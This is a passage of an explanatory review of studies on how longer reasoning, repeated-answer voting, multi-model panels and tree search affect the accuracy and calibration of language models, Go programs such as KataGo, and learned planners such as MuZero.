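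More reasoning brought little consistent gain in accuracy, except where a very small budget had cut the reasoning short. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions answered wrongly rose between low and high effort by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. In 95 percent of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, the model had declined to answer at low effort.

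The share of wrong answers is the product of two rates:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong answer}) = \Pr(\text{answers}) \times \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers})$$

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions at low effort and gets 10 of them wrong. At high effort, it answers 70 and gets 38 wrong. The extra effort adds two right answers and 28 wrong ones. A benchmark that reports only accuracy across all 100 questions would show a small improvement, from 30% to 32%.

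By contrast, two models gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. Wrong answers fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In about nine out of ten cases where an error disappeared, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the right answer. Longer reasoning therefore seems to make some models more willing to answer and others less willing.

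A model might answer more often because its confidence has risen, or because it has started answering at lower confidence. Zhao and colleagues found signs of rising confidence in gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning. In one example, the model first suggested that a researcher might have received an honour in 2005. It then wrote that his CV and a list on a website could be checked, though it had access to neither, and became "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

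They also report that the wrong answer appeared earlier at high effort, on average 17 percent of the way through the reasoning, compared with 46 percent at low effort. But high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens. Most of the additional reasoning still came after the model had first mentioned the wrong answer. The model also returned to that answer more often at high effort, which fits confirmation bias better than the timing does.

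*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a related explanation, that longer reasoning may make a model's text more consistent with itself and the model may report higher confidence as a result. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy when the model wrote all of the text, because each new sentence builds on the earlier ones and adds no outside check.

### Derivable answers and missing facts

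Many of these results fit a distinction between questions that contain the information needed to answer them and questions that don't. A model that knows the methods can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the problem itself, but more reasoning cannot recover an unknown person's birthday if the date was not in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues express this limit mathematically. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates, and the trained model contains an amount of information I about which one it is. However long the model reasons, the chance that it fails to give the right answer is at least

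$$1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday that the model knows nothing about, I is zero and m is 365, so the chance of failure is at least 88 percent. The true figure is higher, because a blind guess is wrong 364 times in 365. The formula doesn't include the number of reasoning tokens, which explains why accuracy stays flat when the model reasons for longer. It doesn't explain why confidence rises, since a model could reason about the birthday for an hour and still decline to answer.

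A search tool can supply information the model lacks. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy on a test of hard-to-find facts from 41 to 53 percent and cut its share of wrong answers from 17 to 8 percent. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Podolak and Verma's results on facts need not contradict this, even though R1's confidence became more informative while its accuracy hardly changed. They measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, while Zhao and colleagues counted how often models chose to answer. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident in every answer before it reasons, and afterwards is 95 percent confident in its right answers and 85 percent confident in its wrong ones. Its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1. But if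 it answers whenever its confidence is above 80 percent, it goes from declining every question to answering all of them, including those it gets wrong.

The studies also differ in their baselines. Podolak and Verma compared no reasoning with some reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some with more, and they note that some reasoning can still be better than none. A model may identify several plausible answers in the first few hundred tokens, then become confident in one of them over the next few thousand. No experiment covered here has followed the same model through both stages while recording its confidence and letting it decline to answer.

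### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions have no answer that a model could either derive or remember. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tested seven models on 31 such questions, including forecasts of one-off events and questions about invented objects. Each had "cannot be determined" among its options, which Bogdan counted as the right answer. Another 14 questions, on arithmetic and known probabilities, had definite answers. The prompt asked for a direct answer or for reasoning of different lengths:

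| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to three steps | 66.5% |
| About seven steps | 64.7% |
| About fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| No limit on steps | 62.1% |

Accuracy on the questions with definite answers changed by less than 2 points on average. Bogdan registered the prediction in advance and estimates the drop on the unanswerable questions at 17 points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 26.

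Most of the drop came with the first few steps of reasoning. The drop was 10.6 points between a direct answer and three steps, and only 4.4 more between three steps and unlimited reasoning. The effect varied widely between models. It was nearly 40 points for Qwen2.5 14B, much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

Bogdan didn't ask the models how confident they were, and picking an outcome isn't always a sign of overconfidence. Twenty of the 31 questions were forecasts, and a model that picks the most likely place for a future treaty may have only 40 percent confidence in that guess. Picking an answer is a clearer sign of overconfidence on questions about invented objects, where nothing supports any of the options. The experiment shows that reasoning makes some models less likely to answer that a question is open, which matches gpt-oss-20b's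 behavior on obscure facts.

### Stopping when the model seems ready

If extra reasoning is sometimes wasted or harmful, a developer might stop the model as soon as it seems ready to answer. Early-stopping methods check the reasoning at intervals and end it when, in effect, they judge that the answer is likely to be right. Some have the model give provisional answers and wait until these stop changing. Others use token probabilities or a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and stop when the signal is strong enough.

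Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten of these methods on five open models. They recorded one full reasoning trace for each question, then replayed it to see where each method would have stopped and what the model would have answered at that point. The table shows accuracy for two of the models. DEER, one of the better methods, tries short continuations where the reasoning changes direction.

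| Accuracy (%) | gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | Qwen3.5-4B, maths and science | gpt-oss-20b, facts | Qwen3.5-4B, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1 | 46.9 | 53.6 | 52.4 |
| Stopped by DEER | 77.3 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| Full reasoning | 82.4 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 56.9 |
| Best budget in hindsight | 89.4 | 86.5 | 70.3 | 68.3 |

For most methods, the most common failure was stopping too early. The signals indicated that an answer was ready when the model still needed to reason further, which is a form of overconfidence. The signals were especially poor on factual questions, where stopping Qwen3.5-4B early gave worse results than no reasoning at all.

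The last row overstates the possible improvement because it counts a question as solved if any of the tested budgets produced a right answer, even by a lucky guess. Many of the factual questions had two options, and a model guessing at random on one of these at five different budgets would be right at least once 97 percent of the time.

Models sometimes reached a right answer, then changed it to a wrong one as they kept reasoning. After one method had stopped gpt-oss-20b at a right answer, stopping later in the same reasoning gave a wrong one in 0.8 percent of cases on AIME mathematics problems, but in 13 percent on graduate-level science questions and 10 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Google's small Gemma 4 model, however, switched from right to wrong more often on AIME problems (9.6 percent) than on one of the two factual sets (3.1 percent), so mathematics was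 not always less affected than factual questions.

Some of these reversals happen by chance, because a model can give different answers from the same reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by stopping the models at random points and collecting eight answers at each. Averaged over pairs of stopping points, the drops in accuracy were only 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would produce, and 3.6 points larger in the worst case. Extra reasoning can reduce accuracy, but too little reasoning was a bigger problem in these tests.

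### When a model has to answer early

A model that must answer hard mathematics questions before it finishes reasoning is likely to be wrong, and its stated confidence may reveal little about which answers are wrong. Token probabilities may be a better guide. In Jurayj and colleagues' experiment, these probabilities were mostly below the 0.95 threshold for answering when the reasoning budget was small, so the software would usually have declined to answer. That result comes from short numerical answers and may not hold for longer ones.

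A confidence correction fitted at one reasoning budget can also be wrong at another. In Podolak and Verma's study, R1 was overconfident by at least 45 points without reasoning and by about 26 after a few hundred tokens. A developer who calibrated the model after full reasoning and then cut its reasoning short would correct its confidence by too little. In this respect, changing the budget is a distribution shift, even if the questions stay the same.

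Forcing a model to stop reasoning early may not work as intended either. Nguyen and colleagues found signs that Qwen3.5-4B continued reasoning in its final answer after nearly half of the early stops, while gpt-oss-20b hardly ever did. An application that compares the two models under the same token budget could therefore be ending the reasoning of only one of them.

Training can make confidence more reliable across reasoning budgets. After reinforcement learning, a model's stated confidence can bunch at a few high values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by adding a training stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to state lower confidence on tasks it solves less reliably. With Qwen3-8B, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) at every reasoning budget tested, while accuracy stayed about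 the same. At 10,000 tokens, ECE fell from 0.227 to 0.110.

Qwen3-8B is a small model, and companies seldom publish calibration results for their leading commercial models, let alone results for each effort setting. A developer who switches such a model from high to low effort to save time therefore usually can't look up whether answers given with 90 percent confidence are still correct as often. To find out, the developer would have to test the model at both settings on questions with known answers and record its confidence in each answer.

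## Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can ask a model the same question many times instead of having it reason for longer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. A method called self-consistency returns the most common answer, and many systems also use the share of answers that agree with it as a measure of confidence. This method removes occasional mistakes, but it can't correct one that the model makes most of the time.

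### The same vote for right and wrong answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of samples n, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\Pr(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If p is above one half, this approaches 100 percent as n grows. The result is called the Condorcet Jury Theorem, and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes it as the basis for voting in competition mathematics. If p is below one half, the same formula approaches zero. With 101 samples:

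| | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share for the winning answer | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a second vote has the same winner | 96% | 96% |
| Chance that the winner is right | 98% | 2% |

The votes look the same in both cases, so on a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, confidence based on agreement would have an AUROC of 0.5.

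On real tests, p varies from question to question. For questions with two possible answers, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as votes are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which p is below one half.

### How much error the runs share

The same limit applies to numerical estimates. Suppose each run's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n runs combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances:

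$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term in the brackets. With ρ = 0.3 and n = 100, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.55σ. Treating the runs as independent would give 0.10σ, which greatly understates the uncertainty. The 100 runs are equivalent to about three independent ones, and no number of runs would be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

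To measure ρ, a researcher needs many questions with known answers. Comparing the runs on a single question isn't enough, because the shared error shifts all of them together.

The formula holds for any set of simulations built on one model of the world. Suppose a simulator underestimates a car's braking distance by 5 metres because it assumes a dry road, and random differences between rollouts add a spread of 10 metres. The average appears accurate to within about 1 metre with 100 rollouts and 0.1 metres with 10,000, but it is still about 5 metres too short in both cases. If a planner compares many options and picks the one with the best estimate, that estimate is also probably too favourable.

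Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any one question, a model's answers varied independently around their own average. But that average was usually wrong, so across questions the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906.

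Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7 percent. If each model's answers had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models in a team see each other's answers and revise their own. Three rounds of revision cut the spread within teams by 93 percent but reduced the shared error by only about 1 percent.

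### An audit of high-agreement answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement as a confidence signal using 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1. A group of 53 graduate students had collected the answers, drawing 50 samples per question. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options.

Ding analysed 12 sets of results, which covered eight combinations of model, prompt and test because some were repeated. In all 12, higher agreement went with a better chance that the majority was right. But the rank correlation was never above 0.59, and it was as low as 0.20 for the full-size GPT-4.1 on GPQA. The table shows the GPQA results:

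| | Average agreement | Majority right | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's majority answer was right 48 percent of the time overall and 52 percent of the time when agreement was at least 80 percent, so high agreement was little help in identifying correct answers. For the mini model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 58 percent overall to 72 percent at the same level of agreement.

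Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the mini model's majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 35 percent of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56 percent. Developers can reduce this false agreement by shuffling the options between samples.

The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more often than the mini model's but were no more accurate. A small test of newer models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

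### When voting makes a question worse

Voting among a model's repeated answers can raise its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this with two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. With 64 samples, voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3 to 31.3 percent. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen and 66 percent for Llama.

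The average still rises because voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. If the right answer appears in 40 percent of samples and each of three wrong ones in 20 percent, the vote nearly always picks the right one, a gain of about 60 points. If the right answer appears in 30 percent of samples and a wrong one in 50 percent, the vote nearly always fails, a loss of about 30 points. The loss stays below 50 points because a right answer given in more than half the samples would win the vote, while the gain can approach 75 points when there are four possible answers. The largest changes Bahuguna observed were a loss of 47 points and a gain of 70.

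Agreement didn't identify the questions on which voting would help. In the group with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time. Llama's was right 28.6 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

Token probabilities didn't help to choose between conflicting answers either. Even when a Qwen sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next most likely letter. Once the model has written out its reasoning, it gives almost all the probability to whatever answer the reasoning led to.

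### Why wrong answers agree

Wrong answers might agree because the model tends to give a particular wrong answer to each question, or because something else links the samples in one batch. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, separated these explanations using Ding's data. For each question, they used other batches of samples to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent votes at those rates.

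The simulated votes reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on wrong GPQA answers and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. The rest may reflect the students' different prompts. When Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models with a fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. Samples can therefore be independent and still agree on a wrong answer, as in the 40 percent example.

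Training can strengthen these preferences. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to answer mathematics problems directly. Between the first and fourth pass through the training data, the chance that a single answer was right rose from 4.4 to 7.4 percent. But the chance that at least one of 256 answers was right fell from 65 to 45 percent, because the model had become more confident in its top answers, most of which were wrong.

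### Confident errors in radiology

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. The researchers measured confidence by how much a model's repeated answers agreed, with 100 meaning all were the same.

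When the models answered from memory, their average confidence was 94.9 for right answers and 87.8 for these high-risk errors. A clinic that sent only low-agreement answers to a doctor would have missed many of these errors. In eight models that Wind and colleagues tested with repeated samples, voting raised accuracy only from 79.3 to 80.0 percent and lowered high-risk errors only from 9.4 to 9.1 percent.

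### Asking different models

Models from different developers may make different mistakes, so agreement between them could be better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among one model's samples. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this by having Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and comparing Qwen's own majority vote with a choice based on independent answers from a panel that also included DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On 30 AIME problems from 2024, Qwen's vote picked the right answer to 11 and the panel picked the right answer to 17, which were all the problems where at least one of Qwen's 12 solutions was correct.

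The panel's advantage depends on how often the models make the same mistake. If s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer, the chance that all M models agree on it is

$$\Pr(\text{all agree on it})=\Pr(\text{all wrong})\times s^M$$

Suppose four models all fail on the same 20 percent of questions, and s is each model's chance of giving the popular wrong answer to one of them. All four will give that answer on about 1 percent of all questions if s is 0.5, and on 13 percent if s is 0.9. In Liu's tests, the models never all agreed on a wrong answer to the 2024 AIME problems, but they did on 14 percent of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The panel's most common answer was right on only 46 percent of MMLU-Pro questions, so its unanimous answers were right on at most 46 percent, and at least 24 percent of its unanimous answers must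 have been wrong.

Liu's results need replicating because some of the scores are suspiciously low. The panel got 37 percent of the GPQA questions right, while Ding found that Sonnet 4.6 alone got 63 percent right on a sample of them.

Other studies found more overlap between models' mistakes. When GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong in Ding's test, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, though a few of the official answers may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The three coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested also mostly agreed on predictions that proved wrong.

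Errors are less correlated between different models than between repeated answers from one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated a correlation of 0.591 between models, which would make 30 answers from different models equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for a single model. Mixed teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than teams built from one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. A developer who already knows which model is most accurate may therefore do better to use its answers and check them when the other models disagree.

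### Where agreement is useful

On tasks that a model usually gets right, agreement among its answers is a good sign that the majority answer is correct. Qwen's majority vote in Liu's experiment was right on 95 percent of MATH-500 problems and 97 percent of school mathematics problems. On an unfamiliar task where the model's most common answer is right only half the time, an equally strong majority may be right no more than half the time.

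Even on Ding's hard questions, agreement had some value for predicting correctness. Zhang and colleagues calculate an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement tracked correctness at least as well as stated confidence did, though the difference could be due to chance. Stopping as soon as the samples agreed also reduced computing, using an average of 20 samples instead of 50 with no more errors.

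Detecting a likely error is easier than correcting it. In a small test, *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) used agreement across reworded prompts to decide when to replace an answer. Agreement separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but the replacements changed none of the outcomes. Agreement is still useful if a person or another system can take over the doubtful cases.

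Correcting a shared error usually requires new information. Wind and colleagues gave their 34 models short explanations written by clinicians, which raised average accuracy from 73.5 to 94.1 percent and cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 percent. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so these gains are the most that could be expected from outside evidence. Articles retrieved from a radiology website raised accuracy only to 76.0 percent.

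Outside evidence can also introduce shared errors. In a panel of Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1, retrieved articles reduced the majority's mistakes from 29 to 26 of the 200 questions. But the number of questions on which all three models chose the same wrong option rose from 14 to 18, perhaps because they all received the same articles.

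## Go programs and planners that search many possible futures

Repeated answers from one language model tend to share its mistakes, but a Go program can use extra computing to correct its first estimate. It plays out possible moves and replies on a simulated board and evaluates each new position. Go is close to an ideal case for search because its rules are fixed and the simulated board is exact. Even so, programs far stronger than any human have lost to weak opponents while estimating that they were almost certain to win.

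### How a Go program searches

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, and the value estimates the chance of winning from a position. KataGo learns both by playing against itself.

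Its search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each visit follows the tree down to a new position, which the network evaluates. A move's estimate is the average value of all the positions examined after it. When it is KataGo's turn at a position x in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest total of

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)}$$

V̄ is the average value, π is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of positions examined from that point on, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term and follows the lowest total. When the search reaches its visit limit, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

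In ordinary play, more search makes KataGo much stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that the strongest version in 2022 played like a weak professional without search and surpassed all humans when it used more than 128 visits per move. For an older version, they estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds 834 Elo rating points. That is about 148 points per doubling, enough to win roughly 70 percent of games against the same program with half the search. These estimates are approximate because they link many matches between programs to only a few against professionals.

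### Losing with 99 percent confidence

Wang and colleagues trained opponents, which they call adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. The adversaries repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its moves.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the rules in use. In a sample of 250 games, the chance of winning that KataGo estimated after its final move was always above 99.5 percent, but it won only three of them. A small amount of search, 32 visits per move, was enough to stop the adversary from exploiting KataGo.

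The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which found a weakness that search did not remove as easily. This adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Even someone who had played for only a few months might see the danger in time. Changing the colour of one stone to break a ring could greatly change the network's evaluation while hardly affecting the real state of the game, so the network seems to misjudge rings in particular.

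The second adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 percent for most of the game, then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. If that estimate were 99 percent midway through all 1,000 games, its Brier score would be about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

KataGo's predictions were much better in games against itself. The adversary is designed to produce positions that KataGo misjudges, much as *Humanity's Last Exam* uses questions chosen because models had failed them. The results therefore don't measure KataGo's calibration in ordinary games, but they show that its confidence is a poor guide against an opponent looking for its mistakes. A human Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against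 a top-ranked KataGo program online. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo through general skill at Go.

### What more search fixed

The adversary won less often as KataGo searched more:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Chance could explain the difference between the last two results. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, yet KataGo won only 28 percent of those games. Some of its improvement may also have come from how the adversary planned. The adversary chose its moves as if KataGo would play without searching, so it predicted KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searched more.

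To test KataGo's judgement more directly, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was its last chance to win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 100,000 and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

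Search helps here when it reaches the capture, because the stones then come off the simulated board and the network no longer has to evaluate whether the ring is safe. If the search stops earlier, every position it examines may still contain the ring. The network can then make the same mistake in all of them, and averaging its evaluations won't remove the error.

The amount of search needed to foresee a capture grows quickly with the number of moves before it. If each turn offers four plausible moves, looking two moves further ahead means examining 16 times as many sequences. The fully trained adversary exploited this by setting up captures that KataGo had to foresee earlier. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in an earlier adversary's wins against KataGo with less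 search.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's developers began training against the ring attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against that version when it used 4,096 visits per move.

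In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small areas of the board and gradually combines them, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings.

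New or retrained adversaries beat all three, even when the defenders used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All of these adversaries won by capturing rings. The rings differed in size, shape or the stones inside them, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. The transformer also lost, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think the cause may be self-play training, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does.

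The defences did make attacks harder, and more search sometimes stopped most of the attacks that still worked. Another adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits, but in only 4 percent when it used 4,096. This defender's confidence could therefore be reliable when it has time to search extensively and unreliable under a tighter time limit.

### Why the best-looking option is overestimated

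In those games, an opponent searched for KataGo's errors. Even without an opponent, a planner's own errors can mislead it, because it picks the option with the highest estimated value, and overestimated options are more likely to rank highest.

Suppose n options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest has an expected value of

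$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{i\le n}\varepsilon_i\Bigr]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that an error is below x. The integral averages x over all the ways one error can equal x while the other n − 1 are smaller.

Searching more options is useful if their true values also vary. The table compares options of equal value with options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. In the second case, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average.

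| Options | Equal values: best estimate | Equal values: truth | Varying values: best estimate | Varying values: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

When the options' true values vary, a planner that searches more options chooses a better one but overestimates its value by more, so its confidence becomes less accurate. The estimate is 1.09 too high with 10 options and 2.29 too high with 1,000.

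The problem is worse when some options are less familiar than others. Suppose all 100 options have a true value of zero, but ten of them are unfamiliar and have errors three times as large. The highest estimate among those ten will average about 4.6, compared with about 2.5 among the other 90, so the planner will usually pick an unfamiliar option.

If the errors come from chance events in the rollouts, a planner can get an unbiased estimate by choosing an option and then running new rollouts for it alone. With options of equal value, the new estimate would average zero. But if the simulator or value network consistently overrates the option, new rollouts will repeat the error.

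### Planners that learn their own simulator

Many planners don't have an exact simulator and must learn a model of how the world responds to their actions. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind studied MuZero, a program that learns such a model along with a policy and a value estimate, then searches much as KataGo does.

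Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on a simplified Pac-Man game with ten simulations per move, then tested it in new mazes with more simulations per move. Performance rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. They attribute the fall to small errors in the learned model that build up over longer simulated sequences. If each step enlarged an error by 10 percent, for instance, the error would be 117 times as large after 50 steps.

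MuZero did somewhat better with the game's real simulator in place of its learned model, and its performance didn't begin to fall until 3,125 simulations. The real simulator makes no prediction errors, so this later decline probably came from errors in the value estimate and the policy. Even at its best, searching with the simulator improved MuZero's performance in new mazes much less than training on those mazes would have.

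Another test supports this explanation. MuZero's normal search concentrates on actions to which its policy gives a high probability. Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, and performance collapsed even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, a five-step breadth-first search evaluated each action once and picked the one with the highest value. It did much worse than following the policy without any search. MuZero had seldom learned from the results of unlikely actions, so its value estimates for them were probably less accurate, like those for the unfamiliar options in the example above.

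Search was more useful during training than during testing. Versions of MuZero that searched while learning but not in the final test reached a median of 90 percent of the full program's performance across eight tasks. A system that must act quickly may therefore benefit more from computing power used before deployment. Go was one of the exceptions, as searching during play still helped a great deal.

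### A perfect model is not enough

A planner can also fail by missing a good plan altogether. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of states in which one action moves forward and every other action leads to a permanent dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. A planner samples m random plans of n steps each, choosing among A actions at every step. Its chance of finding a plan that avoids the dead end is

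$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\Bigr)^m$$

If a planner can take ten actions at each step, samples 1,000 plans at random, and only one possible plan works, its chance of finding that plan is 63 percent for three-step plans and about one in ten million for ten-step plans, even if its model and value estimates are perfect. With ten steps, it would almost always find only worthless plans and so underestimate its prospects. It could avoid this by checking the value of each next state and moving to the best one. Real planners reduce the problem by sampling actions that a trained policy recommends and looking only a few steps ahead.

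Chang and colleagues then tested search on simulated robots using two similar learning methods: TD-MPC2, which searches three steps ahead, and MR.Q, which normally acts without searching. Search improved TD-MPC2's performance on 12 of 17 tasks. When they added the same search to MR.Q, its performance fell on 16 of the 17, although its model predicted the next state more accurately than TD-MPC2's on 13 of them.

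The explanation is that MR.Q learns to predict how well its policy will do, but search selects different actions from those the policy would take. The value network then has to estimate the value of actions unlike those it was trained on, and search favours the ones it overestimates. Adding search made MR.Q's values too high on nearly every task. Search helped on only one task, which also had the least overestimation.

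### Choosing by the lowest estimate

To counter this, Chang and colleagues trained ten value networks and used the lowest estimate in both training and search. As with the ensembles of image classifiers, their estimates should vary most in unfamiliar cases, so taking the minimum penalises unfamiliar actions.

If the ten networks make independent errors, the lowest of their estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low. In the earlier example with 100 options, using the lowest estimate reduces the estimated value of a familiar option by about 1.5 and of an unfamiliar one by about 4.6, so the planner will usually choose a familiar option. If all ten networks overrate the same action, though, the lowest estimate will still be too high.

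The table gives average scores on four groups of robot tasks. The scales differ between columns, and the pessimistic version includes a few other small changes to MR.Q.

| | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Search with pessimistic values | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

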